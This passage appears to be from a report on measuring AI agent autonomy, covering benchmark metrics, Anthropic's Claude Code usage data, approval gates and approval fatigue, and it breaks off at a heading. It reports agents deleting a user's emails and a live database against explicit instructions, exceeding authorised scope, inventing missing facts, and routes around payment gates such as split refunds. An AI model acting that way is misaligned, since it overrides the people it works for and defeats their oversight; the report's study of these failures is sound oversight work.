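Wang and her co-authors make the difficulty of the task the measure itself. In Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, the autonomy level is the highest task complexity at which the agent still succeeds often enough:

Autonomy = max { *k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H* },

where *SR*(*k*) is the share of tasks of complexity *k* that the agent completes and *H* is the success rate the user requires.

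The complexity of a task is the number of its smallest purposeful steps. To find them, the method starts from the record of an agent's run and groups low-level actions, such as clicks, into steps that each have a purpose. It then groups those into larger steps. In one example, a series of clicks on a presentation becomes "adjust title fonts and sizes" and "switch between color themes", and both belong to a larger step of editing the layout and theme. Wang and colleagues prefer this count to the time a person would take, which varies with the person's skill, and to a raw count of actions, which varies with the agent's tools.

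To check the scale, a language model compared tasks at neighbouring levels and judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. A one-level difference between two agents therefore deserves little weight.

Suppose the refund agent completes 98% of two-step tasks, 95% of four-step tasks, 85% of six-step tasks and 60% of eight-step tasks. Its autonomy level is 4 if the shop requires 90% success and 6 if the shop accepts 80%. The level depends on the success threshold, as it does in assisted evaluation.

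Wang and colleagues applied the measure to existing runs from 43 benchmarks. Agents performed best in software engineering, but their success there still fell sharply as complexity rose. They showed greater autonomy on design tasks. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands framework did better than SWE-agent, and Claude models did better than GPT models, particularly on tasks of medium complexity. In fields other than computing, business and office work, most benchmark tasks had a complexity of 6 or less, so an agent's measured level may reflect a shortage of more complex tasks.

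The formula can assign a high level to an agent that often fails at simple tasks. This matters because, in one of the results, agents had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. If an agent succeeds on 70% of two-step tasks and 85% of six-step tasks, a threshold of 80% gives it an autonomy level of 6. A safer rule would work up from the lowest level and stop at the first one where success drops below the threshold.

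The measure helps users decide how much work to hand over. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user wants 80% success and asks an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent has succeeded less often than that on tasks of similar complexity, so the system suggests splitting the job into smaller parts, such as writing one loop of the program. But the result describes what the agent can do, and Wang and colleagues call it a capability boundary. Removing the clerk's gate in the shop would not make the agent any better at six-step tasks.

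The best-known measure of this kind is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, gives GPT-4's horizon as 4 minutes.

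METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also added much longer tasks. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous set.

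METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of one week does not mean that the agent works alone for a week. The figure also does not depend on what anyone permits the agent to do, because METR lets every agent work without approvals up to a limit on time and text. If the shop put GPT-6 Astra inside the refund agent, a 150-dollar refund would still need the clerk's approval.

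### Counting tasks and consultations

A measure of exercised autonomy has to use the interactions between the agent and people. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) count these interactions from logs. They distinguish the authority to make a decision from how independently the agent makes it in practice, which is close to the distinction between permitted and exercised autonomy.

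Their unit is the task, meaning an item on the agent's own list of things to do. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *N*<sub>I</sub> the number the agent created for itself, and *N*<sub>C</sub> the number on which it consulted someone. The initiative rate and consultation rate are

*IR* = *N*<sub>I</sub> / *N* and *CR* = *N*<sub>C</sub> / *N*,

and the autonomy score combines them:

*AS* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *IR* + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *CR*).

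The two weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A company in a heavily regulated business might put more weight on consultation.

Suppose the refund agent receives ten complaints, creates 30 further tasks to deal with them, and consults the clerk on four of the 40. Its initiative rate is 0.75 and its consultation rate is 0.10, so with equal weights its autonomy score is 0.825. If it divided the same work more finely, creating 70 further tasks and still consulting the clerk on four, its initiative rate would rise to 0.875, its consultation rate would fall to 0.05, and its score would rise to 0.9125, even though the customers received the same refunds and the clerk answered the same questions. Scores are therefore comparable only between agents that divide their work in similar ways, and agents built on different models often will not.

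Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation of a supply chain. A factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep their costs low for ten weeks, although an order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Each company's agent began with three goals, could create tasks under them, and had a tool for requesting consultation.

The researchers varied the agents' instructions across five settings modelled on Feng and colleagues' levels. The instructions ranged from having the user drive all decisions at the lowest setting to having the agent resolve every obstacle alone at the highest. The researchers changed one company's instructions at a time and kept the other three at the middle setting. They ran each combination 12 times, for a total of 240 runs.

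The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83, and most were near the top. This is surprising because in two-fifths of the runs the instructions told the agent either to leave the user in charge or to collaborate closely. The agents may often have ignored those instructions, in which case the score captured behaviour that the instructions alone would not reveal. Or the score may hardly reflect differences in autonomy. Trumpler and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow range suggests limited sensitivity. They break the results down by company rather than by instruction and do not state the weights, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

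Trumpler and colleagues also compared the scores with each company's costs. More autonomous distributors had lower costs and more autonomous retailers had higher costs, while the factory and wholesaler showed no clear relationship. They conclude that autonomy is separate from capability, and the mixed results at least suggest that the score does not simply measure how well the agents played.

The further suggestion that retailers may benefit from closer human oversight has less support. The simulated user approved every request and offered no advice, so consulting it could not have improved an order. It also gave the same answer whether an agent needed information or consent.

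### A model as the judge

A tester can have a language model read the record and decide how much the user had to steer, instead of counting requests. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated office work in nine occupations in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. They had a model write requests that needed several tools, then leave out one to three facts that the agent would have to get from the user. In one case, a recruiter asks the agent to arrange interviews for "that senior opening" without giving the job title, the date or the hiring manager's ID.

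The judge receives the request, the expected sequence of tool calls and a condensed record of the run. It can also receive the missing facts and suitable questions for obtaining them. It then gives a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent did not finish, even if the user steered it heavily |
| 2 | The agent completed little without repeated redirection |
| 3 | The agent got part or most of the way, but the user had to step in several times |
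| 4 | The agent finished with limited steering |
| 5 | The agent finished alone, apart from facts only the user could supply |

The judge must not lower the score when an agent asks for a fact it could not have known. For example, an agent that asks the recruiter for the job title can still score 5, although the same question would count against it under Trumpler and colleagues' formula. The judge lowers the score when the user has to steer the agent, such as by correcting the order of the steps or putting it back on course.

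The scale still mixes independence with success. An agent that works without any help and fails gets a 1, the same score as an agent that fails after constant correction, so the tester cannot tell from a low score which of the two happened.

Somerstep and colleagues ran the model Kimi-k2.5 through about 3,200 of these conversations. On a separate scale for the quality of the agent's questions, the most common result was partial clarification, meaning the agent asked for some but not all of the missing facts. Agents still often completed the work autonomously. Somerstep and colleagues suggest that the agents could infer enough from the information they had.

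Some of the high autonomy scores may belong to agents that made up a missing fact and carried on. The requests were meant to withhold only facts that an agent could not guess from context. Kimi-k2.5 also simulated the tools. It was told to check that each call had the required fields and the right types of value, then return a plausible result, so an invented manager ID could pass. The simulated user could not see the tool calls and was told to trust the agent's account of them.

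Somerstep and colleagues also compared these conversations with runs in which the agent had all the facts and no user. Agents followed the overall sequence of work better with a user, but their individual tool calls were less accurate and more of their claims lacked support. The missing facts may explain part of the decline, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption behind the shortcut in assisted evaluation, because a tester who set *T* on the accuracy of tool calls might see an agent do worse in a round with more help.

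### Asking for facts and asking for permission

The refund agent might write to the clerk, "Did this parcel arrive?" or "May I refund 30 dollars?" Both messages interrupt him, but only the second leaves the decision to him. If the shop connected the agent to the courier's tracking system, the agent would no longer need to ask the first question, but it would have no more freedom than before. It could still have to ask the second even if it knew everything about the order.

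Counting questions and requests for approval together can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent asks the clerk three questions about a parcel and then decides by itself to pay the customer. Another asks nothing, prepares the refund and waits for approval. The first agent consults more often, but it is more autonomous because it made the decision to pay. The same problem can affect assisted evaluation, because Feng and colleagues' approver supplies missing passwords as well as consent. The log should therefore record what each request was for.

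Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, distinguish requests for missing information from requests for approval. Their benchmark tests whether a personal assistant can learn how each of four simulated users wants it to behave at work and in private life. It covers 14 preferences. One of them, information elicitation, is whether the assistant should fill gaps with safe assumptions, ask for everything at once, or ask one question at a time. Another, autonomy level, is which actions need approval. An assistant could guess every missing fact and still seek approval before each action, or do the reverse.

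When Li and colleagues told the assistants which setting to use, the assistants selected it almost every time but did not always carry it out correctly. They did worst on five settings, including the two that required them to ask questions. When they had selected the correct setting, they met the standard in only 60% of trials across those five, compared with 95% across the other 25. Where they should have asked questions, they mostly asked too few and acted on assumptions. The judge saw the assistant's reply and the actions that ran, but not which setting the assistant had selected. Testers of autonomy should do the same, since an agent's statement that it will check first is poor evidence that it does.

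### Choosing actions that tell levels apart

Whether a trial can distinguish two levels depends on which actions the task requires. Li and colleagues define three settings for autonomy by what the assistant does before each kind of action:

| Action | Reactive | Self-directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| Write a draft or make a routine change to a record | Asks | Acts | Acts |
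| Make a key change to a record | Asks | Asks | Acts |
| Send a message or take another outward action | Asks | Asks | Acts |

To distinguish the reactive, self-directed and autonomous assistants, a trial needs both an internal action, such as writing a draft, and an outward one, such as sending it. If the task involves only sending an email, the reactive and self-directed assistants both ask first, so the tester cannot tell them apart. If it involves only writing a draft, the self-directed and autonomous assistants both go ahead without asking. Reading information doesn't help distinguish them, because all three do it freely.

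The distinction between reactive and self-directed assistants is finer than the one between Feng and colleagues' levels. Both kinds of assistant may ask their users only for approval, which would make both L4, even though one would interrupt far more often.

Li and colleagues design each task so that the assistant cannot finish it without making the choice. They also check beforehand that every setting works with the available tools, that each would lead to visibly different behaviour, and that the user has a natural way to respond. Without these checks, the assistant might appear cautious only because it could not act.

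A tester could apply this to the refund agent if the shop lets it save draft emails. The test complaint is about a broken 40-dollar mug, and the order record contains a photograph of the damage and the customer's bank details. The agent has to draft a reply and pay the refund. If it asks before drafting, it is reactive. If it drafts the reply but asks before paying, it is self-directed. If it does both without asking, it is autonomous. Because the record is complete, any question to the clerk is unlikely to be a request for facts. A second version could leave out the photograph to test whether the agent asks for evidence or assumes the mug was broken.

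The refund has to be small. At 150 dollars, the software would hold the payment for the clerk whatever the agent tried to do, and the log would show an approval in every run. The tester would confirm that the gate works but not learn whether the agent would have asked for approval without it.

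## What records of real use show

In trials, a tester chooses the tasks, often with a simulated user and nothing at stake. Records of deployed agents cover work for people who want it done and suffer the consequences if it goes wrong, but nobody controls which tasks those people set. If the refund agent consults the clerk less in March than in February, the shop may have changed the model, the clerk may have told it to stop asking, or customers may have sent easier complaints.

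Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of records of real use. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on them. The study covers the months before its publication, so its figures predate the models that can finish a week's worth of human work.

### Sessions and single tool calls

Anthropic used records from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. In Claude Code, it can link a user's requests and follow a job from start to finish, including how long the agent works, when it stops and who stops it. But Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

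Thousands of customers use the API for many kinds of agent, though software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same run, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and examined each separately, along with the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Such a record can show that an agent paid a refund, but not that it paid forty others that morning in separate conversations.

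Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data. Claude classified the data instead, and the researchers checked its answers against internal data where they could.

### Why turn length is a weak proxy

A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

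Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly flat, so the growth is weak evidence about ordinary use. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of users, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks.

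Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. It depends partly on speed. Claude's Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times faster than usual, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes, though the agent would make the same decisions with no more supervision. Sub-agents that work in parallel also shorten a turn, while harder tasks lengthen it. If the refund agent pays a customer after ten seconds, it has acted more independently than if it works for ten minutes and then asks the clerk what to do.

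Anthropic also notes that the longest turns grew smoothly. It argues that they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined their length. It infers that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. This is plausible, but a better model would also cause a smooth rise if users took several weeks to trust it.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Capability and exercised autonomy increased together, so these figures cannot show how much autonomy went unused. Anthropic also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But the horizon measures task difficulty, as Anthropic acknowledges, so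 subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of unused autonomy.

### One product at several levels

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but users can turn on full auto-approval instead. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had run around 750 used it in over 40%. Both groups have the same product, so an inspector who read its code could find both modes, but not how often people choose each one.

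Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

There are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the increase in auto-approval may also come from differences between very heavy users and everyone else, rather than from growing trust. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day.

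On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, a person who accepts or rejects each action is closest to an approver (L4). A Claude Code user who turns on full auto-approval can still interrupt the agent, correct its approach and let it continue, much like a consultant (L3) or a collaborator (L2). Full auto-approval resembles L5 in that no action needs consent, but an L5 user can only switch the agent off. A user who stops approving actions and starts correcting them may therefore move the session to a lower level, even though the settings now permit more autonomy.

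The logs cannot fully show which role a user played, because they don't record whether the user watched an uninterrupted turn or read what they were approving.

### When the agent stops itself

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent therefore exercised less autonomy than its settings allowed, especially on the most complex tasks.

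Claude also sorted a sample of these stops by reason. Each reason suggests a role for the user on Feng and colleagues' scale:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Closest user role |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Consultant (L3) |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Consultant, or collaborator (L2) if the user runs the tests |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Consultant (L3) |
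| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | Approver (L4) |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approver (L4) |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for permission. Many more were requests for information or for a decision about how to do the work.

Some of these stops may come from the software rather than the model. Anthropic mentions Plan Mode, a setting in which Claude Code presents a plan before it changes anything. In Safin and Balta's terms, a pause that this setting requires is a checkpoint, and one that the model chooses is an escalation. The percentages count both together. They also don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

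The 9% figure is also harder to interpret because users do not interrupt only to correct mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7%, the user wanted to take the next step, such as testing the code.

Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy an agent exercises. A level measured from these records therefore applies only to a particular deployment over a particular period. It could change if the users changed, even if the code and the model stayed the same.

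### Scoring actions from 1 to 10

For the API sample, Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 on risk and on autonomy. The risk scale runs from actions where a mistake would have no consequences to those where it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale runs from an agent that appears to be following explicit human instructions to one that appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. It did not define each point on the scales and relied on Claude's general judgement, so it uses the scores only to compare actions.

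| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add disguised backdoors that leak secret access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Run automated checks on a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Send meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploy bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |

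These scores are hard to convert into autonomy levels. An agent that sends meeting reminders may be following a fixed instruction, which should give it a low score, but nobody is directing it when the reminder goes out, which should give it a high one. The average of 7.6 suggests that Claude gave more weight to the absence of a person than to how little the agent had to decide. Customer-service agents that sort incoming requests also scored above 6, so the refund agent might score near the top of this scale even if the clerk had to approve every payment.

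Anthropic cannot tell whether a recorded trade was real or simulated, and it believes that many of the attempts to steal data were security evaluations. Records of real use can therefore include other people's behavioural tests, which may be especially common among the riskiest actions.

Claude also classified 73% of the tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way, and 80% as having at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does routinely.

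The 73% figure probably overstates human involvement in the transcripts. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This could happen with the refund agent, because each of its transcripts includes a complaint written by a human, even though the customer doesn't steer the agent or approve its actions.

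Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Claude found it in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

This seems to conflict with the Claude Code records, in which both questions and interruptions became more common as tasks grew more complex. But a long job can include more human decisions than a short one and still have a lower share of tool calls that involve a person. API customers also run automated systems, such as health checks, that may have no user to answer a question.

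### People the provider cannot see

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, but they can be upper bounds only on involvement that appears in the transcripts. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on Claude through the API. The model requests a 150-dollar refund, and the payment tool holds the request until the clerk accepts it two hours later, then reports to the model that the refund has gone through. Anthropic's record may contain no sign of the clerk, and anyone grading the agent from that record would overrate its autonomy over large refunds. Missing real reviewers makes the estimate too low, and counting imagined ones makes it too high, so the real share of actions with a human in the loop could be above or below 73%.

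Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose an agent handles one coding job with 200 tool calls and 50 refunds with four calls each, and a person supervises only the refunds. Half of the tool calls then have a human in the loop, compared with 50 of the 51 jobs. A regulator who wants to know how many deployments run unsupervised needs the figure for jobs, which the API sample cannot provide.

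Anthropic's records also exclude agents that run on other companies' models, and the published groups omit activities that only a few customers perform. Rare deployments are therefore the least likely to appear, though they might be the ones a regulator most wants to find.

Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to examine whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent through complex technical work. The study extends the record by a few months and adds detail about the users, but it again covers interactive sessions with one company's product.

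### Human involvement in finished code

Some of the review that a model provider doesn't see is recorded publicly. On GitHub, an agent can propose a code change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can review before merging it. In a preview of an index still under development, the website Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests from agents, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars. It found a human reviewer for 45.5% of them.

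The other 54.5% may also have involved a human decision. The developer who merged a change may have read it without filing a review, or may have corrected the agent repeatedly while it was writing. In the second case, GitHub would show no reviewer even if the agent's log showed a heavily supervised session. The two records cover different stages of the work, and a grader would need both to know how much of it the agent did alone.

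A company that employs the developers and runs the agents can in principle combine these records. According to a Google DeepMind figure reported by Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise reports that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

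The 88% figure describes exercised autonomy, measured per code change. It covers a wide range of user roles, since an engineer who wrote half of a change and one who redirected the agent once would both count. The remaining 12% or so of changes are the best candidates for L4 or L5, depending on whether anyone had to approve the change before it took effect.

The share of code that AI writes does not measure its autonomy. The Decoder reported in 2026 that AI was writing 75% of Google's new code. If an engineer asks for a function, rejects the first draft and accepts the second, AI has written every line, but a human has directed the change. A company could reach 100% on this measure with people directing all of the work.

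Outsiders can seldom check such figures. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Even with this access, METR was left with some doubt, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

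Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not show whether anyone could have stopped them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their detail about the surrounding software. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring the agent, but only 6 made clear where a person or policy could intervene. The paper acknowledges that undisclosed controls may exist. The order of events matters most for the refund agent. If it pays 40 dollars at two in the morning and the clerk opens the log at nine, the shop has a record of human review, but the clerk had no chance to prevent the payment.

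## When code inspection gives the wrong level

An inspector might grade the refund agent L4 because a gate in its code holds refunds above 100 dollars for the clerk's approval. That grade is too low if the agent can give customers something of value without going through the gate, if someone later removes the gate, or if the clerk has started approving refunds without considering them. It is too high if the agent leaves much of its freedom unused, or if people check its work somewhere the inspector didn't look.

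### Routes around a gate

Suppose a customer complains about a broken 150-dollar coffee machine. The software holds a refund for the clerk's approval, but the agent can issue 150 dollars of store credit immediately because the shop put no gate on that tool. The agent could also make two 75-dollar refunds without approval unless the software adds up payments on the same order. An inspector who finds the gate on refunds and stops looking will conclude that a person decides on every large payout, even though the agent can make one of any size by itself.

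Most agents offer several routes to the same effect. Dai and colleagues flagged overlapping routes in 152 of their 157 open-source projects, or 96.8%. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, gives its model shell, file, browser and web tools as well as extensions, and a limit on one of these does not automatically apply to the others. A flag means that someone needs to check whether the controls match, and Dai and colleagues did not confirm a fault in any of the projects. But 142 of the 152 had some form of approval or authorisation, so the presence of such a control is weak evidence that it covers every route. They also flagged 123 projects in which an action that is checked in interactive use might be reachable in another mode, such as an automatic one.

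An agent's level of autonomy can also differ between kinds of action. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of an agent that has a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. A single grade for the whole agent would hide this difference.

### Gates that exist only in the prompt

The shop could remove the 100-dollar rule from its payment tool and instead use the agent's prompt to tell it to ask the clerk before any refund above 100 dollars. The two arrangements look alike in the documentation, but with the prompt, the software no longer holds the payment, so the limit works only if the model follows the instruction.

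In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting them anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Her explanation, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, was that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost.

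Compaction is routine in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the orchestration code replaces the earlier history with a summary, usually written by the model. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a controlled version of Yue's accident. Their agent, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had tools to list, read and delete emails, and was instructed "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, they sent the agent a scripted message telling it to continue but not authorising any deletion.

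| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After, where the summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| After, where the summary lost it | 75 | 28 |
| After, where the user repeated the instruction | 100 | 13 |

Most of the deletions happened because the agent had lost the instruction. But in 13 sessions the agent deleted mail even though the user had just repeated it, so the instruction did not reliably prevent deletions even when it was in the model's context.

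Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. An inspector can find part of this risk in the code. The software that Salle and colleagues used reinserts the system prompt after every summary, so rules in the prompt survive, but a rule the user typed survives only if the summary repeats it.

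Clear instructions can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in which each agent sometimes tried to do more than its user had authorised. When the researchers reran the tasks with the authorisation rules spelled out, none of the three proposed an action outside them. An inspector should therefore expect a well-written prompt to lower exercised autonomy but leave permitted autonomy unchanged. When grading permitted autonomy, the inspector should not count a gate that exists only in the prompt.

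The coding platform Replit changed its software after a similar failure. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. Lemkin later recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An inspector can check the configuration for that separation, which does not depend on the model's memory.

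### Changes after the inspection

A grade describes the software on the day of the inspection. If the shop inspects the refund agent in May and connects a loyalty-points tool in June, the May grade doesn't cover the new tool. Dai and colleagues flagged 123 projects in which plugins, imported modules or configured tools could run code from outside the fixed application. In 128 projects, they saw a possible path from the agent's working files to saved settings or other stored state, so one session might affect what the agent can do in the next.

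Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on several of its plans in "auto mode", where a model reviews the agent's actions and no person has to approve each one. A grade based on the default settings in July would have needed to be redone in September. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, so two people with the same version could be allowing their agents different levels of autonomy.

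Users also remove approval gates themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used that setting at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or another common language, which in practice allows almost anything. An inspector who checks only whether approval is switched on will see that it is, but will miss how few actions the user is still asked to approve.

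*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. According to the paper, users did this because answering hundreds of prompts in a session was a burden. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to an accident, since nobody reports the sessions that went well. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompts gave users too little information to judge what they were approving. For instance, a user asked to approve a script by its name can't tell what it will do to their files.

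### What an acceptance rate can show

A gate may cover every route and stay switched on, but the person reviewing requests may still approve whatever arrives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's more recent figure, from August 2026, is 97%. The company takes a rate this high as a sign that many users click without reading, and notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. The comparison is suggestive, but a plan gives users much more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so they might reject more plans even if they read both with equal care.

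In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files may refuse more often. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to low stakes, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

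Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who did not, so knowing about the risk may not be enough to make people pay attention to approval prompts. The sample was not random, and the developers reported their habits from memory.

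Suppose the shop's log shows that the clerk accepted 996 of 1,000 large refunds, in a median time of two seconds. Whether he was careless depends on how many of the requests he should have refused. If *b* is the share of bad requests, *c* the share of bad requests he refuses, and *f* the share of good requests he refuses by mistake, then

refusal rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

The log gives only the left-hand side, which is 0.004. Even if he never refuses a good request, so that *f* is zero, very different clerks fit the same record:

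| Bad requests among the 1,000 | Refused | Bad refunds paid | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |

A 99.6% acceptance rate could come from a clerk with an excellent agent and perfect judgement, or from one who missed nine bad requests in ten. If the clerk caught bad refund requests at the rate Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, his four refusals would imply that he received about 29 bad requests and paid 25 of them.

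The two-second median is more worrying than the acceptance rate, because nobody can open an order, look at a photograph and check a returns policy in two seconds, but it isn't conclusive. The clerk may have read the complaint before the request arrived, or the screen may show a matched return that he can confirm at a glance. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. He may have sensibly spent five minutes on each of the 40 strangest refunds and approved the rest quickly.

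Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found this kind of selective attention in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely people looked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and what could go wrong. Some set limits in advance or reviewed the work afterwards instead of following each step. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since fatigue may be the cause. To find out which explains the clerk's approvals, the shop could plant a few refunds he should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers, or have someone recheck a random sample of those he accepted.

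The refund agent's permitted autonomy is the same whether or not the clerk reviews each request, because the software holds a 150-dollar refund until the clerk clicks to approve it. But a manager may read L4 to mean that a person judges every large refund. If the clerk approves them without judging them, the agent in effect makes those decisions itself, and L4 understates its autonomy. Code inspection cannot detect this, so some monitoring schemes would use approval logs to revise a level.

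### A model in place of the approver

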